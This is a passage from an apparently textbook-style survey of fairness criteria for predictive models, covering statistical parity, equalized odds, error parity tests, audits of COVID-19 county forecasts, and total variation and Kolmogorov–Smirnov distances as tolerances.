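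Yeom and Tschantz work out which fairness criterion fits each worldview. In their terms, a model amplifies disparity if its predictions differ between groups by more than the construct does, measured in total variation distance. For yes/no predictions, this distance is the gap between the groups' rates of yes predictions. They look for criteria that rule out amplification but still allow a perfect predictor.

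If the groups are equal in the construct, a perfect predictor satisfies statistical parity and any gap between the groups' predictions is amplification, so statistical parity is the right criterion. If the records are accurate, a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, and a model that satisfies equalized odds never amplifies disparity.

Equalized odds does not provide this guarantee when the records are biased. For example, courts that use criminal risk scores have data on rearrests, not on crimes. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly makes no errors on these records, so it satisfies equalized odds. It still labels 30% of one group and 20% of the other as high risk, although both groups reoffend at the same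 rate.

The dispute is therefore over a factual premise that the usual data cannot settle. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two worldviews contradict each other when recorded outcomes differ between groups. Anyone choosing a criterion then has to take a position. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is exactly true in practice. They propose a family of intermediate worldviews, with a parameter for how biased the records are against one group, and a corresponding fairness test.

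This reply is strong where the record depends on somebody's discretion, as an arrest does, but weaker for the lender, since a missed payment is close to what the lender wants to predict. Dwork and colleagues describe a different version, which they attribute to one philosophy behind affirmative action. On this view, measurements may miss potential that people could not develop for lack of resources, so one should treat the strongest members of one group as similar to the strongest members of the other. Matching the groups this way at every rank gives the equal-quantiles form of parity.

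This version fits admissions and hiring better than lending. A college or an employer can help people develop their potential, but a loan that someone cannot repay burdens the borrower as well as the lender. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, similarly warns that compensating fully for past injustice could require a bank to approve a large loan for someone who cannot repay it.

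### Parity as a goal about shares

The other reply is to accept the outcome data but deny that predictive accuracy settles who should get what. A university may want its students to reflect the population, or a government may want jobs to go to all groups in proportion to their size, even while accepting that base rates differ and that parity reduces accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that their framework cannot express a goal like adequate representation, because representation is a property of a group, not of an individual.

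*Relative notions of fairness* defends statistical parity against the usual criticism of equal outcomes, that people differ in ability and ambition. It argues that parity allows decisions to reflect these differences between individuals. Parity assumes only that the differences cancel out between groups, so that benefits and burdens should be equal on average. That assumption is most plausible for groups defined by characteristics like race or gender, where past injustice may explain much of the remaining gap.

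Parity can also protect people when groups really do differ. Dwork and colleagues give an example that, scaled to 1,000 people, has a protected group of 100, of whom 90 have low credit scores, and 900 other people, of whom 90 also have low scores. A lender shows everyone with a low score a less attractive loan offer, which may be reasonable. But a hostile lender could replace that offer with an insulting advertisement, which would drive away 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else, while treating people with similar scores alike. Parity would forbid this, but it would also forbid showing the better offer mainly to people with high scores.

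The law may limit how far an institution can pursue equal shares. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by discarding the results of a job-related test because the scores showed a racial gap.

Parity is also an imperfect measure of shares. The same decision can be worth different amounts to different groups. As *Relative notions of fairness* notes, targeted advertising may tell wealthy people about useful products while steering poorer people towards payday loans. Parity also compares shares of applicants rather than of the population. If a bank discourages a random half of one group from applying, the score distribution of that group's applicants stays the same, so parity still holds even though the group gets half as many loans.

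## Error parity

Gursoy and Kakadiaris define error parity as the requirement that prediction errors have the same distribution in every group. That is, P(E ∈ S | A = a) = P(E ∈ S) for every group a and every set S of errors, where E is a person's error, calculated from the prediction f(X) and the outcome Y. Statistical parity does not depend on the outcome, so a predictor can satisfy it while making much larger errors for one group than for another. Setting E equal to the prediction turns error parity into statistical parity, so one test can check both.

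Other researchers use the name more loosely. *FairMT* (2025), which trains one model on several tasks at once, uses "error parity" to mean equal average absolute errors, a mean-based criterion and a version of accuracy parity.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris present error parity as a form of equal opportunity, which they define in the same way as separation, requiring that predictions not depend on group among people with the same outcome. But separation can hold when error parity fails. Suppose that, in both groups, a formula predicts medical costs exactly for everyone whose costs are below $5,000 a year and is $1,000 too low for everyone else. Separation holds because the prediction depends only on the outcome. If 10% of one group and 40% of the other have costs of $5,000 or more, errors of $1,000 are four times as common in the second group, so error parity fails.

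### The choice of error function

Gursoy and Kakadiaris discuss four ways to calculate the error without prescribing one: the signed difference between prediction and outcome, its absolute value, its square, and the difference as a percentage of the outcome. Three simple cases show that the choice can change whether a model satisfies error parity.

| Case | Signed | Absolute | Squared | Percentage |
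|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes are 100. Predictions are 10 too high in group A and 10 too low in group B | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Outcomes are 100 in group A and 1,000 in group B. All predictions are 10 too high | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Outcomes are 100 in group A and 1,000 in group B. All predictions are 10% too high | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |

If the signed errors have the same distribution in both groups, so do their absolute values and squares, but the reverse is not true, as the first case shows. Exact parity in absolute errors is equivalent to exact parity in squared errors, because each determines the other. Percentage errors depend on the outcome as well as the signed error, so they may or may not satisfy parity when the other errors do.

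Gursoy and Kakadiaris think absolute errors are rarely the right choice, since predicting too much and predicting too little usually have different effects, as when a credit limit is set $1,000 too high or $1,000 too low. Percentage errors suit outcomes that vary a lot in size, but they become very large when the outcome is close to zero and are undefined when it is exactly zero. One remedy is to divide by the average of the prediction and the outcome. If several error functions are plausible, Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the analysis with each and reporting all the results.

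### Equal averages, different errors

Suppose every prediction in group A is off by 10, while in group B 90% of predictions are exactly right and 10% are off by 100. In each group, predictions are too high as often as they are too low.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 | 10 |
| Mean squared error | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share with no error | 0% | 90% |
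| Share with an error above 50 | 0% | 10% |

Accuracy parity holds if it uses absolute errors and fails if it uses squared errors. Error parity fails with either.

The failure does not show which group is worse off. If the predictions determine a monthly benefit payment, a $10 error may be a nuisance while a $100 error may mean missing the rent, which would make group B worse off. But if every error means a day spent on an appeal, group A is worse off. Gursoy and Kakadiaris acknowledge that their method tests for unfairness but does not measure its extent.

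### A test in two steps

An auditor sees only a sample of errors, so the groups' distributions will differ a little by chance. Gursoy and Kakadiaris first use the Anderson–Darling test to check whether all the errors could have come from one distribution. At each error value, the test squares the gap between a group's CDF and the pooled CDF, H, and divides by H(1 − H). It then averages these terms over the pooled sample and adds up the groups' results, weighted by group size. H(1 − H) is 0.25 at the median and about 0.01 at the first percentile, so the same gap counts about 25 times as much at the first percentile.

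This weighting is the main reason for choosing the Anderson–Darling test over the better-known Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses only the largest gap and is not very sensitive to the tails, where the most damaging errors often are. Software for comparing more than two groups is also easier to find for the Anderson–Darling test, and earlier research suggests that it needs less data.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris conclude that the system is fair if the test does not reject equal distributions. This is too strong, because the test may have too little data to detect a difference. If 1% of a group suffers a very large error, a sample of 50 people from that group will contain none of these errors about 60% of the time. Gursoy and Kakadiaris point out that ten people, five from each group, are enough for a result at the 1% level, since there are 252 ways to divide ten people into two sets of five and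 the two most extreme make up 0.8% of them. A significant result is therefore possible with ten people, but the test may still be unlikely to detect a real disparity.

If the test does reject, the second step looks for the kind of difference. It compares each pair of groups on four statistics, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris illustrate with a system that sets credit limits for women and men:

- **Mean.** If the mean error is above zero for men and below zero for women, men get more credit than they should and women get less.
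- **Variance.** If the means are equal but men's errors vary more, some men gain from limits that are too high while others lose from limits that are too low.
- **Skewness**, the average cubed distance from the mean in standard deviations. A group with high skewness has a few members with limits far too high. If the group's mean is no higher than the other's, the rest of its members pay for this.
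- **Kurtosis**, the same average with fourth powers. A group with high kurtosis has more extreme errors, in one direction or both.

For each statistic, the test shuffles the group labels thousands of times and recalculates the difference between the groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. Gursoy and Kakadiaris chose this method because prediction errors often violate assumptions that the standard tests of equal means make, such as normal distributions or equal variances, and because they knew of no test for comparing skewness or kurtosis.

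DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain that a permutation test is exact only for the hypothesis that the groups' whole distributions are identical. The Anderson–Darling test has already rejected that hypothesis by the second step. The permutation test of means can then reject because the variances differ, even if the means are equal. Suppose one group is three times as large as the other, and the standard deviation of the errors is 1 in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. By DiCiccio and colleagues' formulas, the true variance of the difference in means is 13/7 times its variance under shuffling. A test at the 1% level would then wrongly reject equal means about 6% of the time.

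The remedy is to divide the difference in means by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after every shuffle. DiCiccio and colleagues show that this makes the test valid in large samples and limits the risk of naming the wrong group as having the higher mean. In simulations in *Randomization Inference* (2024), the unadjusted test rejected too often, and the adjustment brought the rejection rate to about the right level.

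Two error distributions can match on all four statistics and still differ, so the Anderson–Darling test may reject even when the second step finds no difference.

### County forecasts of COVID-19

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried the method on forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021. The forecasts came from a federal programme that collected them from more than 20 research teams and combined them into an ensemble. Gursoy and Kakadiaris dropped any model with fewer than 150,000 predictions, which left the ensemble and the models from Columbia University, Facebook, Johns Hopkins University and the University of Virginia. They also removed every county-week with fewer than 100 new cases, because some counties are very small and official revisions sometimes produced negative counts. Each model still had at least 44,000 predictions.

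They divided the counties by the share of residents who are white and not Hispanic. They labeled the 2,494 counties above the national share, slightly under 60%, "White" and the other 648 "Non-White". A county that is 55% white therefore counts as Non-White. They measured error as the percentage difference between predicted and actual cases, so a negative error means the forecast was too low.

The Anderson–Darling test rejected equal error distributions at the 1% level for all five models. The second step used 100,000 shuffles and gave these means and standard deviations.

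| Model | Mean error, White | Mean error, Non-White | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% |
| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% | 59% | 112% |
| Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55% | 66% |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% |

The mean error was significantly lower in White counties for every model. The ensemble, for instance, predicted 10% too few cases in White counties and 6% too few in Non-White counties. Errors varied significantly more in Non-White counties for every model except Virginia's. Skewness differed significantly only for the ensemble. Kurtosis did not differ significantly for any model. For Johns Hopkins it was 940 in White counties and 1,550 in Non-White counties, but a few extreme errors can produce a gap like that by chance.

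These errors could disadvantage either group. Forecasts that are too low could mean fewer health resources for White counties, but also looser restrictions. Less consistent forecasts could lead to poor policy in Non-White counties. Gursoy and Kakadiaris note that most of the differences in variance are small and may not matter in practice. They also found that many of the forecasts that were too low in White counties were for zero cases, which suggests a specific fault rather than a general tendency.

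They list several limits: case counts are not equally accurate everywhere, the county labels are debatable, the smallest county-weeks are missing, and an error function designed around policy decisions might be better. They regard the study as motivation for further work, not as conclusive evidence.

The rule about 100 cases could distort the comparison. A forecast of 95 cases stays in the data if 110 people fall ill but drops out if 80 do. Among counties with about 100 cases a week, the rule therefore keeps more forecasts that were too low than too high. This may lower the mean error most in the group with more small counties. Shuffling also treats predictions as independent, although a county's errors in successive weeks are probably related.

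In a larger audit, *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. They examined forecasts by 36 teams for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022. They fitted a regression relating each county's forecast error, adjusted for population, to its shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, rather than sorting the counties into two groups. The regression controlled for age, health, state and type of model. Errors (on a square-root scale) were 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations than for white ones, 2.4% lower for Black populations and 48.5% lower for Asian ones. Errors were 6.5% higher in small towns and rural areas than in large metropolitan areas.

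A single "Non-White" group would mix these opposite patterns. The error measures also differ, and a loss that is never negative can't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. A regression of this kind compares average errors, not whole distributions, although Abrar and colleagues describe their criterion as error parity.

### The need for reliable outcomes

Unlike statistical parity, error parity needs the true outcomes. Gursoy and Kakadiaris require the outcomes to be available, reliable and unbiased. They recommend continuous monitoring because nobody can be certain that a test set meets this standard.

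COVID-19 case counts pose the same problem as the rearrest data that courts use. Abrar and colleagues report that some communities, including Latino and rural ones, had less access to testing, so official counts missed more of their cases. A model that matched these counts exactly would satisfy error parity, but it would underestimate actual infections more in these communities than elsewhere.

Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An audit of errors therefore covers only approved borrowers, who may differ from rejected applicants in ways that vary by group.

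### The conflict with statistical parity

If average outcomes differ between groups, no predictor can satisfy both statistical parity and error parity with signed errors. A group's mean signed error is its mean prediction minus its mean outcome, so for any two groups:

gap in mean error = gap in mean prediction − gap in mean outcome

Under statistical parity the mean predictions are equal, so the gap in mean error has the same size as the gap in mean outcomes. Suppose people with mental health disorders cost an insurer $10,000 a year on average and other enrollees cost $6,000. If both groups have a mean prediction of $7,000, the formula predicts $3,000 too little on average for the first group and $1,000 too much for the second. Any other common mean prediction also leaves a gap of $4,000. Equal mean predictions are enough to produce this gap, even if the distributions of predictions differ.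 Error parity with signed errors would require the mean predictions to differ by exactly $4,000.

With absolute errors, the two criteria can both hold, but only if the errors are large. A group's mean absolute error is at least the size of its mean signed error, so the groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least the gap in mean outcomes. Zhao (2021) proves the same bound by a more general route in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*. In the insurance example, the two errors add up to at least $4,000, so if they are equal, each is at least $2,000.

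Zhao gives a case that reaches this limit. The features have the same distribution in both groups, but for people with the same features, the outcome is x − 1 in the first group and x + 1 in the second, where x is a number calculated from the features. Predicting x for each person satisfies statistical parity, and because every absolute error is 1, it also satisfies error parity with absolute errors. But the predictions are too high for everyone in the first group and too low for everyone in the second. Absolute errors don't distinguish the two, which supports Gursoy and Kakadiaris's doubts about using them.

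There is little evidence about which criteria the public would prefer when they conflict. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, describe their survey as the first on perceptions of fairness for numerical predictions. It concerned a tool that US surgeons use when offered a kidney for a patient. The tool predicts how long the patient would wait for another good kidney and how likely the patient is to die before then.

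The researchers recruited 85 people online, kept the 83 who passed attention checks, and modeled the responses of 75. Each participant saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, along with the tool's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. They rated the tool's fairness from 1 to 7 with respect to age, gender and race. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much weight on each of three criteria, independence, separation and sufficiency, would best explain the ratings, rather than asking participants to choose a definition of fairness. Independence is the same as statistical parity. Separation requires equal predictions across groups among patients for whom surgeons made the same decision, and sufficiency requires equal decisions across groups among patients with the same prediction.

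| | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Race | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Age | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Independence received the lowest weight in all three comparisons, but the margin was wide only for race. The estimated overall rating was 7 (completely fair) for gender and race and 1 (completely unfair) for age. Telukunta and colleagues argue that the differences by age are medically justified and that the public needs a better explanation of them.

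This study is weak evidence about error parity, which was not one of the options. Its versions of separation and sufficiency depend on what surgeons decided, not on how long patients waited or whether they died, so the results do not show that people care about equal prediction errors. In a simulation in which a third of the participants favoured each criterion, the method gave inconsistent answers about which was preferred, so the nearly equal weights for gender deserve little trust. The sample was also younger and more educated than the US population, and only 3.4% of it was Hispanic, compared with 18% in the census.

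### Groups that are harder to predict

Error parity can fail even when predictions are the best possible from the available features. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a part that the features determine and normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The first part is the average outcome for people with the same features, and a predictor that predicts it exactly has errors equal to the noise. Errors larger than 2 in absolute value then occur in about 5% of cases in group A and 32% in group B.

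The same thing happens to the lender, whose scores are probabilities, so the criterion applies to them too. The scores are accurate in both groups, but the absolute error is only 0.1 for 18% of group A and 54% of group B. The largest error, 0.9, is also more common in group B, at 6% against 2%. It occurs when someone with a score of 0.9 defaults or someone with a score of 0.1 repays.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris interpret high kurtosis in a group's errors as a sign that the model does not learn well for that group. A similar inference from variance would be wrong in the example with noise, where the model has learned everything there is to learn. Chi and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' mean squared errors is at most the sum of two terms. One grows with the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which depends only on the data. The other grows with the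 difference between the groups' average predictions among people with the same outcome, which a developer can reduce.

One way to reduce a gap is to collect better data. More training examples help only if the model has not yet learned how features relate to outcomes. Once it has, only new features can help, by explaining part of what looked like noise. In the example, new features would need to explain 75% of the remaining variance in group B to reduce its standard deviation from 2 to 1. Chi and colleagues point out that collecting more data can be slow, expensive or impossible, for example in education and autonomous driving.

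Another response is to make the predictions for group A worse. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.73 to group A's predictions would give both groups the same error distribution, so error parity would hold exactly, with errors above 2 in 32% of cases in both groups. This is levelling down, and a developer who trains a model to satisfy error parity may cause some of it unintentionally.

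Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, trained a forecasting model with such a goal. At intervals during training, their method regresses the errors on counties' racial composition and increases the penalty for errors wherever it finds a significant relationship. This made the average errors of different groups more similar than three rival methods did. They relaxed the criterion to differences in mean errors and labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the forecasts for the worse-off groups got better, so such results should be read together with each group's own error.

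Bounded group loss does not encourage leveling down. In the example with noise, group B just meets a ceiling of 4 on the mean squared error, and group A's accurate predictions can stay as they are. The ceiling can also apply to the tail of the error distribution, which error parity is meant to protect. If the loss is 1 for an error above 2 and 0 otherwise, a ceiling of 0.35 means that at most 35% of each group may have such an error. Group A's 5% and group B's 32% would both pass. Whether they should pass depends on the source of the noise. If the lender keeps poorer records on group B, it can fix them, and a failed test of error parity is a good reason to check. If the outcome is less predictable in group B, a ceiling is the more reasonable requirement.

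## Total variation distance as a tolerance

Exact parity of scores or errors rarely holds in practice, so an auditor needs a tolerance ε for the distance between the groups' distributions. According to Chzhen and Schreuder, the most common relaxations of statistical parity use the total variation distance (TV) or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. TV is the stricter of the two.

### Three equivalent definitions

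Let P_A(s) and P_B(s) be the shares of groups A and B that get the score s. TV has three definitions, which always give the same number:

1. The largest gap over all sets of scores: the maximum of |P_A(S) − P_B(S)| over every set S.
2. Half the summed difference: ½ Σ |P_A(s) − P_B(s)|, with one term for each score.
3. The smallest chance that a pair differs. Someone draws pairs of people, one from each group, using any method that preserves each group's own distribution of scores. TV is the lowest probability of unequal scores that any such method can achieve.

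The table works them out for the lender's five scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Difference (A − B) | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | −20 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | +10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | +20 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | +10 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | −20 | 10% |

The gap for a set of scores is the sum of the differences in its rows. The gap is largest when the set contains every score that is more common in group B and no others. That set is {0.1, 0.9}, which has 60% of group B and 20% of group A, so TV is 0.4. The remaining scores give the same gap in the other direction (80% of group A and 40% of group B), because each group's shares add up to 100%. The absolute differences therefore add up to twice the largest gap, or 0.8, and half of that is again 0.4.

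The third definition depends on how often two paired people can have the same score. Both can score 0.1 in at most 10% of pairs, because only 10% of group A score 0.1. The limit for each score is the smaller of the two groups' shares, and the limits add up to 60%, so at least 40% of pairs must have different scores. The lender can reach this minimum by matching as many people as possible at each score and then pairing up whoever is left. Pairing people at random would give different scores in 82% of pairs.

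Valiant and Wootters (2025), in *Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling*, give a simpler case with a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In the pairing that makes the coins disagree least often, the second coin lands heads whenever the first does, and also on a fifth of the first coin's tails. The coins then disagree 10% of the time, which is their TV. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *Total variation, statistical models, and lower bounds* (2025), show that the same argument works for continuous scores, with integrals in place of sums.

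The pairing also shows that TV is the smallest share of group B whose scores the lender would have to change to give group B the same distribution as group A. Here that is 40% of the group, made up of 20% who score 0.1 and 20% who score 0.9.

TV ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, only when some set of scores contains everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Some measures leave out the factor of ½. The area between the groups' density curves, which Han and colleagues propose as a fairness metric, is twice the TV, so a tolerance of 0.1 on that area is a tolerance of 0.05 on TV.

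### What a tolerance guarantees

If TV is at most ε, no yes/no rule that uses only the score can select the two groups at rates more than ε apart. This holds because any such rule selects a set of scores, which need not be all the scores above a cutoff. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score 0.9, rejects those who score 0.1, and sends everyone else to manual review. Then 80% of group A and 40% of group B go to review. No cutoff produces a gap above 20 points, but the predictor fails any TV tolerance below 0.4.

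The guarantee also covers decisions that involve chance. Lecture slides by Yanjun Han (2021) list another formula for TV, the largest gap between the groups' averages of any function with values between 0 and 1. One such function is the probability of approval at each score. If the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9 and a random half of those who score 0.7, it approves 20% of group A and 35% of group B. This gap of 15 percentage points is the average of the gaps from approving only those who score 0.9 and from approving everyone who scores 0.9 or 0.7.

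A score between 0 and 1 is a function of this kind, so the groups' mean scores also differ by at most ε. If scores have no upper limit, a small TV tolerance limits the share of people affected but not the size of the effect on each, so the means can differ by any amount. For example, if an insurer charges two groups identically except that 1% of one group pays $50,000 extra, TV is at most 0.01 but the mean prices differ by $500.

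Further processing of the score cannot increase TV. Suppose the lender replaces its five scores with three bands, low (0.1 and 0.3), medium (0.5) and high (0.7 and 0.9). Group A splits 30%, 40% and 30%, and group B splits 40%, 20% and 40%, so TV falls to 0.2. Banding cannot raise TV because any set of bands corresponds to a set of the original scores, and TV is already the largest gap between the groups over all such sets. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) states the general result, which also allows random processing. Processing that gives each score its own new value, such as converting scores to points, leaves TV unchanged.

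The same result applies when a predictor turns features into scores. In *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, Farokhi (2021) proves that the dependence of a model's output on a protected attribute is at most the TV between the groups' input data. This bound is of little use when the features together reveal the group, because the TV between the inputs is then close to 1. Farokhi therefore proposes making the smallest change to the data that brings the groups' inputs within a chosen TV of each other.

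As with exact parity, these guarantees no longer hold once someone adds other information. The tolerance therefore limits the gap between groups in who goes to manual review, but not in who gets approved there.

### Guessing someone's group

TV also measures how well someone can guess an applicant's group from the score alone. If the groups are equally large, the best strategy is to guess whichever group has that score more often, which here means group B at 0.1 and 0.9 and group A otherwise. This is right for 80% of group A and 60% of group B, or 70% overall. For any two equally large groups, the best strategy is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so a tolerance of ε caps the success rate at (1 + ε)/2.

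When the groups differ in size, the cap applies to the average of the two groups' success rates, which *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) calls balanced accuracy. Ordinary accuracy can exceed the cap, because if 90% of applicants are from group A, always guessing A is right 90% of the time without using the score.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) shows that any classifier can be used to guess an applicant's group. Suppose the lender approves 10% of group A and 30% of group B at a cutoff of 0.9. Someone who guesses B for every approved applicant and A for every rejected one is right for 90% of group A and 30% of group B, or 60% on average. The best guesser does at least as well, so its success rate limits the gap that any rule based on the score can produce. A developer can therefore train a second model to guess the group and treat its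 success as a warning. If that model guesses badly, however, it may be because the model is weak, not because the score is fair.

### Statistical parity up to a bias

Dwork and colleagues use TV to set a tolerance for statistical parity. Their classifier M can be randomized, so it assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome. Averaging these probabilities over a group S gives the group's outcome distribution, μ_S. M satisfies statistical parity between groups S and T up to bias ε if TV(μ_S, μ_T) ≤ ε.

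They conclude that the groups' probabilities of any set of outcomes differ by at most ε, which is the first definition of TV, and that, once someone knows a person's outcome, the probabilities that the person is from S and from T also differ by at most ε. The second conclusion does not follow for a tolerance above zero, even when the groups are equally large. In the lender's example TV is 0.4, but an applicant who scores 0.9 has a 75% chance of being from group B and a 25% chance of being from group A, a difference of 50 points. The difference can be larger for rare scores. If 1% of one group and nobody in the other get a certain score, anyone with that score is certain to be from the first group, although TV may be only 0.01. Averaged over all the lender's applicants, the difference is exactly 0.4, the same as TV.

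The rule about further processing also explains why their method for "fair affirmative action" works. The method randomly matches each member of the protected group to someone outside it, so that the distribution of matches is within a TV of ε of the distribution of the outside group. Each member of the protected group then gets the outcome that their match would get. Parity holds up to ε for any rule the vendor applies to the outside group, because applying the rule is further processing.

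A TV tolerance limits the difference between two groups' probabilities, not their ratio. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives the example of a tolerance of 0.05 for a yes/no classifier, which allows selection rates of 60% and 56% but not 60% and 52%. The same tolerance allows rates of 6% and 1%, which make one group six times as likely to be selected. When the benefit is scarce, the tolerance therefore has to be small relative to the selection rate. The paper treats the choice of tolerance as a policy decision that depends on the application.

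Dwork and colleagues also consider a distance that does limit ratios, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the groups' probabilities of any one outcome. In the lender's example the largest ratio is 3, at scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so the distance is about 1.1. A small value of this distance guarantees a small TV, but not the other way around. The distance is infinite whenever one group never gets an outcome that the other sometimes gets, however rare that outcome is.

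### Distance from the pooled distribution

With several groups, TV can be reduced to a single number in more than one way. Chzhen and Schreuder define a predictor's "TV unfairness" as the sum of the TVs between each group's distribution and the pooled distribution.

For two groups, this sum equals the TV between them. Let group A be a share w of the population. The pooled distribution is w P_A + (1 − w) P_B, so

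P_A − pooled = (1 − w)(P_A − P_B)

P_B − pooled = −w(P_A − P_B)

Group A's distance from the pool is therefore (1 − w) × TV(A, B), and group B's is w × TV(A, B). The two distances add up to TV(A, B) for any w. With equal groups, the lender's distances are both 0.2. If group A makes up 75% of applicants, they are 0.1 and 0.3, and the sum is still 0.4. The larger group is always closer to the pool because it makes up more of it.

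With more than two groups, the two measures can differ. If three equally large groups have no scores in common, each is 2/3 from the pool and the sum is 2, although no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. A sum of at most ε guarantees that every pair of groups is within ε, but if every pair is within ε, the sum can be as high as (K − 1)ε for K groups. A tolerance of 0.1 on the sum is therefore stricter than the same tolerance on each pair, increasingly so as the number of groups grows.

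Chzhen and Schreuder object that ε has no intuitive interpretation in these measures. The objection is weak for two groups, since ε is the largest possible gap in outcomes and also determines how well anyone can guess the group. It is stronger for the sum over many groups, where ε has neither meaning.

### Interleaved scores

Chzhen and Schreuder also object that TV is extremely sensitive to small changes in the distributions. Suppose the lender's scores for group A are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and its scores for group B over 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, with 2% of each group at each of its scores. People at the same rank in the two groups differ by only 0.01, and at any cutoff the groups' selection rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. But no score occurs in both groups, so TV is 1, the same as if everyone in group A scored 0 and everyone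 in group B scored 1.

This can happen by accident. If a scorecard awards an even number of points for every answer, plus one point for living in a region where all of group B and nobody from group A lives, the two distributions interleave, because group A's scores are all even and group B's are all odd.

TV is 1 because it counts how many scores differ, regardless of how far apart they are. It therefore doesn't fall as the scores get closer. If everyone in group A scores 0.5 and the lender moves all of group B from 0.9 to 0.51, TV stays at 1 until the scores match exactly. TV can also stay at 1 while two distributions become practically the same. *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence* (Nobel, 2023) compares the total of n coin flips, suitably scaled, with the normal curve that it approaches as n grows. The largest gap between the two CDFs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n,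 but TV is 1 for every n because the total has only finitely many possible values and a normal distribution gives any finite set a probability of zero.

Interleaving is harmless only if the steps are small. In a four-person example from Han and colleagues, one group scores 0.35 and 0.55 and the other 0.45 and 0.65. TV is again 1, but here a cutoff of 0.6 selects half of the second group and nobody in the first.

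Whether a TV of 1 is a false alarm depends on who will use the score. In the example with 50 scores per group, the last digit reveals everyone's group, so a rule that approves only even last digits would accept all of group A and none of group B. A lender with a cutoff would never use such a rule, but a hostile buyer of the scores could, and a model trained on the scores might pick up the pattern without anyone intending it. Jovanović and colleagues look for guarantees that hold even if later users of the data try to discriminate, so TV is the right distance for them. For a lender that only applies a cutoff, a TV tolerance is far stricter than necessary, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0.02 here, is more relevant.

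### Continuous scores and categories

The problem arises mainly with some continuous or very finely graded scores. If both groups' scores follow smooth curves, a small shift gives a small TV. The Washington lecture notes prove that when two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and slightly different means, TV is about 0.4 times the difference in means, measured in standard deviations. With means of 0.50 and 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.1, TV is about 0.04. The same shift of 0.01 gave a TV of 1 when the scores interleaved. TV depends on the fine detail of the distributions, which can change with something as trivial as one branch rounding its scores while another does not. A sample of continuous scores always has this problem because hardly any two people in it share a score, so estimating TV from data requires smoothing or grouping.

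*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) avoids the difficulty for numerical predictions by measuring the tolerance in Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far scores have to move.

The problem disappears when there are few categories. For yes/no decisions, TV is the gap between the groups' selection rates. The lender's five scores are 0.2 apart, so a difference between two of them is never trivial, and a TV of 0.4 reflects a real difference in treatment. TV also works for categories with no natural order, where cutoffs make no sense. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor. Segments such as "White Picket Fences" have no order, but TV can still compare how two groups are spread across them.

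Another option is to turn a continuous score into categories. Rounding the interleaved scores down to one decimal place puts 10% of each group at each of ten values, so TV falls from 1 to 0. *FARE* applies this idea to the features. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and later users learn only which cell a person is in. Because there are so few possible values, Jovanović and colleagues can put a reliable upper limit on the TV between the groups, which is intractable for the neural networks that other methods use. That limit holds for every classifier trained on the cells.

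The guarantee covers only what the later user receives. If the lender audits the rounded scores but gives its loan officers the originals, an audited TV of 0 does not limit how much the officers' decisions can differ between the groups.

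## Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance as a tolerance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (KS) between two groups is the largest vertical gap between their CDFs, or the maximum of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| over all t. The lender's CDFs differ by 20 percentage points at scores of 0.1 and 0.7 and by 10 at 0.3 and 0.5, so KS is 0.2.

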